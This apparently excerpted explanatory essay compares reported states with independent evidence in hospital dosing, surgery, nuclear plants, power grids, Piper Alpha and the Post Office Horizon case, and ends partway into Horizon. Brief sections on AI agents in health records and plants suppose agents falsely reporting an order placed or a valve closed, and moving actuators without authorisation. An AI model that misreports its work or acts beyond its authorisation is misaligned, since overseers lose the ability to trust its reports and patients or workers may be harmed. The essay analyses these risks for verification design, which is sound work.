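x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025, lets an agent pay for a web service in digital currency. The merchant can look up the transfer on a blockchain, a public log of transactions, which provides direct evidence that money moved. The blockchain does not record what the agent's owner wanted, and it has no equivalent of a card hold or a dispute. A payer who wants time to check a payment has to delay it before the agent signs it.

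A signed mandate is good evidence of permission, and a line on a bank statement or a blockchain entry is good evidence of payment. Matching them requires a shared identifier. If the mandate's identifier is sent with the payment and appears on the bank statement, software can match the permission, the order and the payment line by line. It can also count how often an agent has used the same permission, which matters because a $200 limit per purchase allows two purchases of $180 each.

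## How do hospitals check orders and doses against the record?

Nobody can take back an injected drug, so hospitals compare a drug with the doctor's order several times before the patient gets it. For the last comparison, a nurse scans the barcodes on the drug's package and the patient's wristband at the bedside. In 2016, 92.6% of US hospitals scanned barcodes at the bedside, up from 1.5% in 2002, according to *The Impact of Technology on Safe Medicines Use and Pharmacy Practice*.

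### One order, from entry to injection

Suppose a doctor orders 4 mg of morphine by injection, as needed for pain, at most once every four hours. The ward stocks morphine in 10 mg syringes. Hospitals differ in the details, but the steps typically look like this:

| Step | Event in the patient's record | Mismatch that interrupts the dose |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor enters the order | morphine, 4 mg, with the patient, route and interval | an allergy, or a dose above the usual limit |
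| A pharmacist checks the order | order approved | a conflict with another drug or with an illness |
| A nurse takes the drug from a locked cabinet | one 10 mg syringe removed for this patient | no approved order for this drug |
| The nurse scans the syringe | drug, strength and time | a wrong drug or strength, a cancelled order, or a dose that comes too early |
| The nurse scans the wristband | the patient's identity | an order that belongs to someone else |
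| The nurse injects the drug and charts the dose | 4 mg given at 14:00 | none |

A mismatch at the bedside usually interrupts the nurse without blocking the dose. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) describes how nurses either correct the mistake, for example by finding the right drug, or override the alert and enter a reason. In the morphine example, the scan can raise an alert because the syringe holds more than the doctor ordered, even though nothing is wrong. The nurse then has to override the alert and change the recorded dose to 4 mg. Nurses also need overrides because a torn barcode could otherwise keep a patient from getting pain relief.

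The scans work as a safeguard because they happen shortly before the injection. If the doctor cancels the order at 13:55, a scan at 13:59 can still raise an alert, even though the pharmacist approved the order that morning. But the scans compare the drug only with the order. If the doctor typed 40 mg instead of 4 mg and the pharmacist missed it, both barcodes would match and the scans would not catch the wrong dose.

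The last event in the table is also weaker evidence than the scans before it. The scanner identifies a package and a wristband, but no device detects the injection, so "4 mg given" is the nurse's own status report. An infusion pump gives better evidence because it can log the volume it has pumped.

### How much does scanning help?

Poon and colleagues, in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010), compared units at a US academic medical centre before and after it introduced scanning. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses. Errors other than wrong timing fell from 11.5% of doses to 6.8%, and potentially harmful errors of this kind fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. Nurses also gave fewer doses too early or too late, but the rate of potentially harmful timing errors didn't change significantly.

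Errors in transcribing orders fell from 6.1% to zero, probably because of the electronic medication record that the hospital introduced together with wristband scanning. Scanning can't explain the drop, because it doesn't affect how staff copy an order. Since the hospital made both changes at once, it's hard to say how much of the fall in bedside errors came from scanning.

A newer Dutch study has a similar problem. Jessurun, Hunfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning*, observed 3,120 doses in two rounds on six wards of a university hospital. Between the rounds, the hospital introduced both barcode scanning and a machine that packs single doses in labelled bags. The share of doses with an error fell from 19.5% to 15.8%, and potentially harmful errors fell from 44 to 5.

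But the nurses scanned the patient's wristband only 13.6% of the time and the drug's barcode 55.9% of the time. With so few wristband scans, the packing machine may account for much of the improvement, especially the fall in forgotten doses from 4.6% to 2.0%. The software also didn't check the number of tablets, so a nurse who scanned the right drug could still give twice the dose.

In *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning*, Barakat and Franklin (2020) compared two similar surgical wards in a UK hospital, one with scanning and one without. Nurses checked the patient's identity for 100% of doses on the ward with scanning and 74% on the other. Drug rounds took about as long on both. Because the study compared only two wards, many things other than scanning could explain the difference in identity checks.

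The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Scanning medication administration systems* (2021), a summary of the research, concludes that scanning probably reduces errors. It warns that much of the evidence comes from before-and-after studies without a control group, mostly in hospitals that were introducing electronic medication records at the same time. The evidence supports using scanners but doesn't establish how many errors a particular ward would avoid.

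### Clean logs of checks that nobody made

Koppel and colleagues studied five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006 and found 15 ways of working around the intended procedure. Some leave a visible gap in the log, such as an override, but others produce the same entries as a proper check.

| What the nurse did | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| Scanned a copy of the wristband's barcode that was taped to a doorframe | the right patient |
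| Scanned one package four times instead of four packages once | four packages of the right drug |
| Charted a tablet that the patient then didn't swallow | a dose given |
| Gave 4 mg from a 10 mg syringe and left the automatic entry unchanged | 10 mg given |

The nurses had put copies of wristband barcodes on carts, clipboards, scanners and their own belts. A scan of a copy shows only that someone scanned a code with that patient's number, and the nurse may be standing next to a different patient. A hospital could search its log for signs of this, such as scans of patients in distant rooms a few seconds apart, but scanning a copy on the correct patient's doorframe would not produce such signs.

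The reasons for workarounds were often practical. Wristbands were wet or chewed, batteries were dead, and some carts didn't fit through the patient's door. If the cart stayed in the corridor, nurses couldn't see a warning that they had the wrong patient. In one month of data from four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the drug check for 10.3% of doses. In about three-quarters of these overrides, the stated reason was that the barcode wouldn't scan.

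Such reasons aren't reliable either. *Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications* covers 613,868 doses on five wards of a London hospital group in 2019 and 2020. Over time, nurses increasingly gave "barcode unreadable", the first option on the menu, as the reason for not scanning. Observers at the hospital group also saw staff click past the prompt without trying to scan. A hospital that believed these entries might buy new labels for a problem caused by lack of time.

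The share of drugs that nurses scanned ranged from 5.6% on the busiest London ward to 67% on another. It fell over time on four of the five wards, but rose from under 20% to over 55% on the fifth, where a senior nurse led a campaign with regular feedback.

Workload also seems to affect how often nurses work around barcode checks. Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, observed 5,793 doses in four Dutch hospitals and found at least one workaround in 62.7% of them. The odds of a workaround were more than five times as high with six or more patients per nurse as with five or fewer. The study can't prove that workload caused the difference, but it suggests that stricter rules alone won't prevent workarounds.

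When nurses do scan, the alerts can prevent mistakes. On four of the London wards, 216 of 586 mismatch alerts in one month (37%) changed what the nurse did. Nurses acted on 82% of the alerts about a wrong wristband, but on only 27% of those about a cancelled or expired order. Nurses were sometimes right to ignore an alert. For example, the software could warn of a wrong drug when a nurse used two 2.5 mg tablets for a 5 mg dose. Frequent false alarms like this may lead nurses to ignore real ones.

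### How late charting leads to a second dose

Suppose the first nurse injects the morphine at 14:00 but has to leave for an emergency before charting it. At 14:30, the patient is still in pain and asks another nurse for help. The record shows the last dose at 09:30, five hours earlier, so the software raises no alert about the interval. The second nurse scans the right drug and the right patient, and gives another 4 mg. When the first nurse charts the 14:00 dose at 14:50, the record shows two doses half an hour apart, but the patient has already received both.

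The interval rule failed because it counted a missing entry as proof that nobody had given the drug, when the entry was only late. The software applied the rule correctly, and nobody in this example skipped a scan out of carelessness.

Koppel and colleagues found workarounds that included charting a dose long after giving it, and nurses still do this. *I know I shouldn't but …*, a study of nurses using electronic medication records, describes some who worked from a printed copy of the record when giving drugs and signed off the doses beforehand or afterwards.

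Charting too early causes the opposite error. The software in the study by Koppel and colleagues prompted nurses to chart a dose as soon as they had scanned the drug, when they might still have to crush a tablet or wait for the patient to swallow it. If the patient then refuses the drug, the record wrongly shows that the dose was given, and the next nurse has no reason to offer it again.

The cabinet's log can help with a dose that nobody has charted. If it shows that someone took out a morphine syringe for this patient at 13:57 and the record contains no matching dose, the verdict should be "undetermined" rather than "no dose given". The removal doesn't prove that the patient got the morphine, since the syringe may still be in the first nurse's pocket, so the second nurse should ask the first. Asking delays pain relief by a few minutes, but a second dose can slow the patient's breathing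 dangerously.

### When the electronic record is down

During short failures, nurses can override the scan. In the month of data that Koppel and colleagues analysed, nurses gave equipment problems, such as dead batteries or computer downtime, as the reason for 1,334 overrides of the patient check and 575 of the drug check. A longer failure also hides the orders and the earlier doses, so hospitals prepare a fallback on paper. A typical plan works like this:

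1. While the record is working, a separate computer regularly saves a copy of each patient's orders and recent doses.
2. When the record fails, staff print the latest copy and chart every new dose on it by hand.
3. When the record works again, staff enter the handwritten doses with the times at which they gave them.
4. Only then do nurses go back to giving drugs from the electronic list.

The dangerous moments are the switch from the electronic record to paper and the switch back. If the last copy dates from 13:45 and the record fails at 14:05, the printout won't include morphine given at 14:00, so nurses have to tell each other about doses given in the last few minutes before the failure. When the electronic record returns, its list may show every dose from the outage as overdue until someone enters the paper charts. A nurse who works from that list before then could give a whole afternoon's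 drugs twice.

The recorded times also have to be right. If a nurse gives morphine at 14:30 but records it as given at 18:10, when she enters it, software that enforces a four-hour gap will treat the next dose as too early until 22:10, even though the patient could have had it from 18:30.

### "All correct" before the wound is closed

Surgeons use gauze sponges to soak up blood, and a sponge left inside a patient can cause an infection and require another operation. Nurses therefore count the sponges before the operation and again before the surgeon closes the wound. If the two counts match, they report that the count is correct. Like a control total in accounting, this check can miss an error if the first count is wrong. If a pack contains 11 sponges instead of 10 and nobody notices, a final count of 10 looks correct even though one sponge is still in the patient.

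*Retained surgical sponges* examines 319 reports of sponges left inside patients between 2012 and 2017. Staff had counted the sponges in 247 of these cases and reported a correct count in 199 (80.6%). After vaginal births, they reported a correct count in 33 of 35 cases. An older study by Gawande and colleagues put the share of correct counts at 88%, according to *Lower gastrointestinal bleeding due to colonic fistula caused by a gossypiboma*, a case report on a forgotten sponge.

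These percentages leave out the operations that went well, so they don't show how often a "correct" report is false. The share of failed runs in which an agent claims success has the same limitation. *Evaluation of radiofrequency electronic system in intraoperative monitoring of surgical textiles* cites figures for manual counts in New York heart operations. The count signalled a problem in 77.2% of the operations in which an item was missing, and it was correct in 99.2% of the others.

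Suppose an item is still inside the patient at the final count in 100 of 100,000 operations. With the New York figures, the count would detect 77 of them and miss 23. About 99,100 of the other operations would end with a correct count, so only about one "correct" report in 4,300 would be false. The remaining 800 or so would be false alarms, so more than nine in ten mismatched counts would have a harmless cause. Searching is still worthwhile, because it takes minutes and a second operation is far worse. But a search normally starts only when the numbers disagree, so the 23 missed items would not trigger one.

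An X-ray can find items that the count missed, since sponges contain a marker that shows up on the image. But the case report cites research by Stawicki and colleagues in which the first reading of such X-rays missed nearly half of the retained items. Some images were of poor quality or showed several other dense objects, and some radiologists didn't know they were supposed to look for a sponge.

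Sponges with radio tags allow a more direct test, because a detector searches the patient for the sponge and doesn't depend on the earlier count. The evaluation of the radio system cites a detection rate of 100% for a detector mat, and 96.9% in patients with a body mass index above 40. In its own small experiment, manual counts were wrong in four of 35 repetitions, although the person counting had nothing else to do. The difference between manual counting and the radio system was not statistically significant.

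Among the 319 reports, staff had used radio detection in only nine cases, and it found the sponge in eight. In six of those eight, staff used the detector later than ideal, after closing the wound, and then removed the sponge during the same procedure. In another, the alarm sounded while the patient still had a sponge inside, but staff ignored it because the count had come out correct, even though the detector senses sponges directly. When two checks disagree, it is safer to keep searching until someone has explained the difference.

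### The Therac-25: "no dose"

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987 that caused deaths and serious injuries.

According to *The Operator Interface*, a section of the same paper, the operator set up the machine by hand and then typed the prescription at a console outside the room. Before each treatment, the machine compared the two sets of values and showed "verified" on the screen if they matched. This confirmed the settings but provided no evidence about how much radiation the patient then received.

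In July 1985, an operator in Hamilton, Ontario, started a treatment, and the machine stopped after a few seconds. The screen showed a pause and no dose delivered. The operator could resume with the same settings by pressing a single key, and did so because staff were used to harmless interruptions. The machine stopped again with the same message, and the operator tried several more times. Despite the message, the patient had received a massive overdose.

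The "no dose" message was a false non-completion, and repeating the treatment was the natural response. The message came from the machine that had malfunctioned, and the operator had no second source to check it against. In a later account of the accidents, BTW Media also points to the lack of an independent device that could have stopped the beam. A separate radiation meter would have provided evidence that didn't depend on the machine's software. Without one, the hospital should have counted "no dose" after the beam had started as "undetermined" and stopped treating the patient until someone had measured the beam.

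The patient's body can also provide evidence. In December 1985, a woman treated at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip. Leveson and Turner report that her treatments continued and that nobody acknowledged a malfunction until later accidents were understood. The manufacturer had modified this machine three months earlier in response to the Hamilton overdose.

### AI agents that write orders

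Researchers have started to test AI agents in simulated health records, where a wrong order can't hurt anyone. Two of these tests, *PhysicianBench* (2026) and *MedAgentBench* (2025), use records that follow FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data. In *PhysicianBench*, every task has its own server with a patient's record. The agent can read laboratory results, notes and existing orders, and create new orders for drugs, examinations and appointments. *MedAgentBench* lacks the detailed logging of a hospital system.

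In these setups, if an agent reports that it has ordered 4 mg of morphine, a program can check the report by searching the server for exactly one new order with the right patient, drug, dose and interval. But a score for correct orders doesn't measure honest reporting. An agent may place a medically wrong order and describe it accurately, or claim to have placed an order that the server rejected. Measuring false reports requires separately comparing the agent's closing message with the stored orders, so it is still uncertain how often agents falsely report an order in a health record.

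*FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether agents can read patient records correctly, by having them answer 2,931 clinical questions from those records. An agent also has to read the record correctly before it can safely order another dose.

The test records can blur the difference between an order and a dose. MedAgentBench uses orders from real patient data but leaves out the "as needed" ones, so that the rest approximate the drugs patients actually received. That simplification is reasonable for a benchmark, but an agent on a ward can't make it, because a scheduled order doesn't prove that the patient took the drug, and an as-needed order for morphine may have led to no doses or to six. To judge whether another dose is safe, the agent has to read the record of doses given and, if that record may be out of date, ask a nurse.

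The bedside scan doesn't check whether the order itself is correct, so it offers little protection against an agent's wrong order. If an agent's request times out and the agent places the same morphine order again, both orders may be valid, and a nurse could give a dose for each. The hospital's software should reject the duplicate when the agent submits it, and a pharmacist should approve the agent's orders before the drug leaves the cabinet.

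## How do industrial plants check that equipment is in the reported state?

An industrial plant can put a sensor on a valve to check whether it is closed. But "valve closed" on a control screen can mean either that the control system ordered the valve to close (the commanded state) or that a sensor on the valve registers it as closed (the measured state). Confusing the two contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, the best-known nuclear accident in the United States.

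### Three Mile Island: a light that showed the command

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the radioactivity released had no detectable health effects.

A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the cooling system, as it should, but then stuck open. The valve's light on the control panel showed only whether the control system was sending the signal that held the valve open. When the signal stopped, the light went out, and the operators believed the valve had closed. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) lists the lack of an indicator for the valve's actual position among the root causes and notes that a command to close is not an adequate substitute.

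Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. The NRC explains that no instrument showed how much water covered the reactor core, so the operators judged it from the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer. That level was high because of the leak. To keep the tank from filling completely, the operators cut back the emergency cooling water, which helped uncover the core. A thermometer on the valve's outlet pipe showed unusual heat, but the operators attributed it to a slight leak the valve had before the accident.

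The same accident included a second misleading report. Fourteen seconds in, an operator correctly noted that the emergency pumps for the steam generators were running, but a closed valve on each of the two lines kept the water from getting through. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) lists the closed valves as one of six failures. Two lights on the panel correctly showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The plant had measured that the pumps were running, but the operators needed to know whether water was flowing.

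### Position sensors

After the accident, the NRC required plants to show the position of such relief valves directly. A common way to measure a valve's position is to fit two switches, one that turns on when the valve is fully open and one that turns on when it is fully closed. Two switches can give four combinations:

| "Open" switch | "Closed" switch | Likely meaning | Verdict on "valve closed" |
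|---|---|---|---|
| off | on | closed | confirmed |
| on | off | open | contradicted |
| off | off | moving, stuck halfway, or a broken cable | undetermined |
| on | on | a faulty switch or cable | undetermined |

If a valve had only an "open" switch, a broken cable would look the same as a closed valve. With both an "open" and a "closed" switch, the control system can detect the fault, but it also needs a time limit because both switches are off while the valve is moving. If a valve normally takes eight seconds to close, both switches should be off after four seconds, but if they are still off after twelve, the system should raise an alarm.

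Engineers often mount the switches on the actuator, the motor or air cylinder that turns the valve. If the shaft between the actuator and the valve breaks, the actuator still turns and the switches still signal "closed". A flow meter further down the pipe would show that liquid is still passing. But zero flow doesn't prove that this valve is closed, because another valve on the same pipe may have stopped the liquid. It is therefore best to check both the switches and the flow meter before an irreversible step.

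### Interlocks

An interlock, like a guard in software, blocks a step until certain conditions hold. Suppose a worker reports that a steam vessel has been emptied, and the next step is to open its hatch. If the report is false, the steam can kill the worker. Whatever the worker reports, an interlock keeps the hatch locked until a gauge shows that the pressure is gone and a switch shows that the steam valve is closed.

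Some interlocks need no sensor or software. In a trapped-key system, the key to the steam valve comes out of its lock only when the valve is closed, and removing it locks the valve shut. The same key opens the hatch and can't be removed until the hatch is closed again. So nobody can open the steam valve while the hatch is open.

An interlock checks only the conditions it was designed to check. The key proves that the valve is closed, but steam may remain in the vessel. If dirt blocks the small pipe to the pressure gauge, the gauge may show no pressure while the vessel is still full, and the hatch will unlock. A second gauge on a separate connection reduces this risk. Plants also let staff bypass an interlock for repairs or when a sensor fails. If someone forgets to remove the bypass, the protection stays off while the operators' usual displays look the same, so each bypass needs a time limit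 and a warning that stays on the screen while the bypass is active.

### Select before operate

A breaker is a switch that can interrupt the current in a power line. An operator may control one from a hundred kilometres away, and opening the wrong one can black out a town. IEC 61850, an international standard for communication in substations, therefore offers a command in two steps, called select-before-operate:

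1. The operator's computer selects one breaker and can state the intended position, for example "open".
2. The breaker's controller checks whether the operator has permission, whether the interlocks allow the change and whether anyone else has selected the same breaker. If all is well, it reserves the breaker for a limited time, such as 30 seconds.
3. The operator's computer sends the command to operate. The controller tests the conditions again, because they may have changed since the selection.
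4. The controller moves the breaker and monitors its position contacts.
5. When the contacts show the new position, the controller sends a positive confirmation. If they don't show it in time, it sends a negative one with a reason.

The last step is part of a variant the standard calls "enhanced security". In the simpler variant, the controller only acknowledges the command, which corresponds to the "accepted" stage of a refund, so anyone who wants proof that the breaker opened has to read its position separately.

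The selection protects against garbled messages and against two operators using the same breaker at once. It doesn't help an operator who has picked the wrong breaker, since both steps will name the same wrong one. The contacts can also be wrong, because a high-voltage breaker interrupts three conductors and a mechanical fault may leave one of them connected while the contacts show "open". Measuring the current in each conductor would reveal this if the line was carrying current beforehand.

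If the confirmation gets lost, the operator can usually repeat "open" safely, but not a command such as "switch to the other position".

### Separate safety systems

Chemical plants and refineries usually have a second system that does nothing except shut the process down when it becomes dangerous. This system has its own sensors, controller and shut-off valves. If the normal control system reports a pressure of 5 bar when the real pressure is 20, the safety system relies on its own gauges and shuts the plant down anyway. The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine had no such independent device for its beam.

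Safety systems often use three sensors and act when two of them agree. Let p be the chance that one sensor fails to detect a dangerous pressure. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two of them fail is

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

Suppose a plant shuts down when at least two of three sensors show a high pressure, and each sensor has a 1% chance of missing it. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss it is about 0.03%, some 30 times lower than with one sensor. A single sensor that wrongly shows a high pressure also can't stop the plant. But sensors of the same make can fail for the same reason, such as frost or a wrong calibration. If a shared cause disables all three in 0.1% of cases, the total risk rises to about 0.13%, mostly from the shared cause. In that case, using sensors of different types helps more than adding a fourth of the same type.

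A shut-off valve may also stand open for years and rust in place without anyone noticing. Suppose one in 50 valves gets stuck each year, and staff test every valve once a year. A stuck valve then goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so a valve is out of action about 1% of the time. Testing every three months reduces this to about 0.25%. Without tests, the absence of fault reports is only weak evidence that a valve would close.

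### Testing that the energy is off

Before a mechanic reaches into a machine, someone has to disconnect it from electricity, steam and any other source of energy. The US workplace safety agency set out how in a rule numbered 29 CFR 1910.147, which it published as *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989). The procedure has six steps:

1. Find out which kinds of energy the machine uses and how to control them.
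2. Shut the machine down in the normal way.
3. Disconnect it from every energy source, for example by opening a switch and closing a valve.
4. Put a lock or a warning tag on each switch and valve.
5. Release stored energy, such as air pressure or a raised weight.
6. Verify that the machine is isolated and has no energy left.

After step 4, the worker could truthfully report that the machine is locked out. Step 6 tests whether the lockout worked. OSHAcademy, a training provider, describes trying to restart the machine as one way to do this and notes that some companies call their programme "Lock, Tag, Try". If the worker has locked the neighbouring machine's switch by mistake, the machine to be serviced will start during the test, while nobody's hands are inside it.

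A machine that doesn't start may still have power, because the start button may be broken or an interlock may be blocking it. OSHAcademy therefore also recommends testing for leftover charge, heat and pressure. Electricians also check that their voltage meter works. They test it on a live wire, then on the wire they want to work on, and then on the live wire again. A reading of no voltage shows that the wire is dead only if the meter detected voltage on the live wire both times.

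The result can also go out of date. If pressure could build up again during the work, the rule requires the worker to keep checking until the job is finished. When several people work on one machine, each attaches a personal lock, so nobody can restart it until everyone has removed their lock.

### Checking by balance

Meters can check each other when the laws of physics connect their readings. Suppose a pipe carries 100 units of liquid per minute into a junction, and meters on the two outlets read 60 and 25. Liquid doesn't vanish, so the readings should satisfy

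inflow − outflow 1 − outflow 2 − increase in storage = 0.

A full pipe can't store more liquid, so the last term is zero, and the left side is 100 − 60 − 25 = 15. This difference is called the residual. The missing 15 units may be leaking out or leaving through an unmetered outlet, or one of the three meters may be wrong.

Whether a residual of 15 is large depends on how accurate the meters are. If each has a typical error of 1 unit, the typical error of the residual is √3, or about 1.7 units. A residual of 15 is almost nine times that and can't reasonably be chance. If each meter has a typical error of 5 units, the residual's typical error is 8.7, and a residual of 15 or more in either direction would occur by chance in about one reading in twelve.

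The balance shows that something is wrong but not what. Another meter further along the second outlet can help find the fault. Suppose it reads 40. Then 60 + 40 = 100, so the reading of 25 looks wrong. If there were a leak between the junction and the first meter, both meters on that outlet would read about 25.

### How grid operators find a bad measurement

A power grid has thousands of meters, too many to compare by eye, so grid operators use a program called a state estimator. Using a model of the grid, it searches for the voltages and power flows that obey the laws of physics and best fit all the measurements. It then compares each measurement with this best fit.

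In the pipe example, if every meter has a typical error of 1 unit, the program finds the two outflows that minimize the sum of the squared differences. These are 63 and 34, which add up to an inflow of 97.

| Meter | Reading | Best fit | Residual | Scaled residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet | 100 | 97 | +3 | 4.7 |
| Outlet 1 | 60 | 63 | −3 | 4.7 |
| Outlet 2, first meter | 25 | 34 | −9 | 11.6 |
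| Outlet 2, second meter | 40 | 34 | +6 | 7.7 |

The bad reading pulls the best fit away from the truth, so the good meters have residuals too. To find the bad reading, the program divides each residual by the size expected from ordinary meter errors. A scaled residual above about 3 is suspicious, and here all four exceed that. The program removes only the reading of 25, which has the largest scaled residual, and calculates again. The other three readings now fit perfectly.

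Identifying the faulty meter requires more than the minimum number of meters. With only the original three, the best fit would be 95, 65 and 30, and every meter would differ from it by 5 units, so the program couldn't tell which one was wrong. The program also misses errors that are consistent with each other. If someone changed the inlet reading to 85 and the second outlet's other meter to 25, all four readings would balance, although 15 units per minute were missing.

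The model must also be correct. If a power line has switched off but the model still shows it as connected, correct measurements will look wrong. This happened to the regional grid coordinator in the American Midwest on the day of the 2003 blackout.

### Piper Alpha: two permits for one pump

On 6 July 1988, an explosion on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha started a fire that killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded in 1990 that the most likely cause was the crew's attempt to start a pump that was missing a part.

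The platform had two pumps for condensate, a highly flammable liquid, and needed only one at a time. That day, staff had taken pump A out of service for maintenance. Separately, a contractor had removed the pump's pressure safety valve for testing and covered the open pipe with a metal plate. The valve was not back in place by evening.

Piper Alpha used a permit-to-work system, in which a written permit states what work is under way and when the equipment is safe to use again. The maintenance on pump A and the work on its safety valve had separate permits, and neither referred to the other. At about 21:45, pump B stopped and would not restart. The night crew knew that the maintenance on pump A had not properly begun, so they prepared to put it back into service. They didn't know that its safety valve had been removed. The day shift had not mentioned it at the handover, and staff kept suspended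 permits in the safety office, not in the control room. According to the inquiry, condensate then leaked from the plate fitted in place of the valve, which was not tight, and exploded at about 22:00.

Much of the evidence sank with the platform and many witnesses had died, so Cullen had to work partly from inference. But the weakness in the records doesn't depend on the exact cause of the leak. The paperwork that the crew knew about was accurate, but it didn't show them every open permit that affected pump A or the pipes attached to it, which is what they needed. Someone can find all of those permits in one search if the records are sorted by equipment, but if they are sorted by job, the searcher has to know already which jobs exist.

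A personal lock would have given the crew the same warning without paperwork. If the contractor had locked the pump's inlet valve shut and kept the key until the safety valve was back in place, the night crew would have found the lock when they tried to start the pump.

### The 2003 blackout: silence taken for normality

On 14 August 2003, a blackout left 50 million people without power in the United States and Canada, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. It began in Ohio, in the area served by the power company FirstEnergy.

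Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working without any warning, and the operators continued to work as if the absence of alarms meant nothing was wrong. IT World Canada reports that the server running the software failed at 14:41 and its backup failed at 14:54. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the servers and at 15:08 believed the restart had worked. Alarms were still not coming in, but the staff did not ask the operators whether they were.

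From 15:05, three of the company's high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and switched off one after another. The operators received no alarm for any of them. At 15:36, staff at the Perry nuclear plant called the operators to ask about voltage spikes, and six minutes later they called again to say that the spikes were continuing and the plant might soon have to shut down. But the operators trusted their screens and discounted warnings by phone, according to The Register (2004). By 15:46, the only remaining option was to cut off power to many customers around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late. At 16:06, the loss of another line set off the collapse.

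The regional coordinator might have warned FirstEnergy, but the coordinator's state estimator was not working for most of the time between 12:15 and 15:34. Wrong data about a line had distorted its results, and an engineer turned off its automatic start to fix the problem. IT World Canada reports that he then went to lunch and forgot to turn it back on. Later, another line switched off and the model was not updated, which disrupted the calculation again.

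The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, criticises FirstEnergy for having no procedure to keep operators informed about whether their monitoring tools were working. A heartbeat from the alarm software would have met this need if it came from the component that produced the alarms. A heartbeat from the server would have resumed at 15:08 even though the operators were still receiving no alarms. A regular test alarm that has to appear on the operators' screens checks every step from producing an alarm to displaying it.

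*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the electricity industry's reliability organisation, attributes the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations rather than to the alarm processor's failure. That is fair, because software will sometimes fail. The operators could have treated the calls as independent measurements and checked the lines when the calls contradicted their screens.

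### What official guidance asks for when AI is connected

The main guidance on AI in industrial control is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The guidance says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants, because they can invent plausible data. This fits the principle that a plant's safety system should be separate and work the same way whatever an AI agent reports.

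For other uses, CISA recommends several checks that resemble the older safeguards:

- Staff should learn to test an AI system's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings, or their own senses.
- A person should take part in critical decisions, and plants should limit how far AI controls equipment without one.
- The plant should return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI system's performance falls below a set limit.
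- Logs should record the AI system's decisions under an identity of its own, so that investigators can distinguish them from those of people and other machines.
- Data should flow out of the control network to the AI system, without giving that system permanent access back in.

The last recommendation lowers the risk of an attack, but the AI system then works from a copy that may be out of date. The plant therefore needs to check the equipment directly before an irreversible step.

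Human approval has limits too. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. It adds that AI's false alarms can distract operators and that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant by hand. Approval works best for steps that can wait, such as starting a pump or opening a hatch. An emergency shutdown may have to happen within a second, so it should remain automatic.

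In May 2026, six agencies from five countries followed with guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It mainly covers office and business systems and refers readers to CISA's document for industrial ones. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out most irreversible steps in a plant. It also recommends several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs, which the agents should not be able to write to. A person should approve actions where a mistake could have serious consequences, such as system resets. The designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

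The Australian Signals Directorate also suggests that agents check each other's outputs. In a plant, this is a poor substitute for a sensor, because two agents that read the same faulty gauge will agree, as Citibank's three reviewers did.

According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the US National Security Agency recommended "zero trust" for industrial systems in defence on 8 October 2026. Zero trust means continuously verifying every user, device and message. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* notes that old equipment may not support these controls. Even where equipment does support them, they can confirm who sent a "valve closed" message but not that the valve is closed.

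On 16 October, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents with AI agents, mainly for organisations that train or test them. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies' examples of a control incident include an agent moving physical actuators without authorisation. The agencies also define near misses as events that didn't become an incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one. If an interlock blocks an agent's attempt to open a valve, that could well be a near miss, so a plant should log the attempt and investigate it. An agent that falsely reports a valve as closed may fall outside both definitions, because the definitions concern what agents do rather than what they report.

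## What if the log is wrong and the report is right?

An event log can be wrong, and a check against a faulty log can reject a true report. A well-documented example is Horizon, the accounting software that the British Post Office introduced in its branches from late 1999. For more than a decade, the Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches over shortfalls that Horizon had calculated. Many of them said the figures were wrong, and the software did have faults that could produce such shortfalls.

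### How Horizon could show a false shortfall

Subpostmasters run local post office branches under contract, often inside their own shops. In 2019, a High Court judge ruled on the software in a case that hundreds of them had brought. As Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, explains, Horizon recorded every transaction and used the records to calculate how much cash a branch should hold:

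expected cash = opening cash + recorded receipts − recorded payments,

shortfall = expected cash − counted cash.

Suppose a branch opens with £5,000, takes in £40,000 and pays out £38,000, so it should hold £7,000. If the software records a £2,000 cash delivery twice, it expects £9,000. The subpostmaster appears to be £2,000 short, although no money is missing. The figures would look the same if someone had taken £2,000 from the till.

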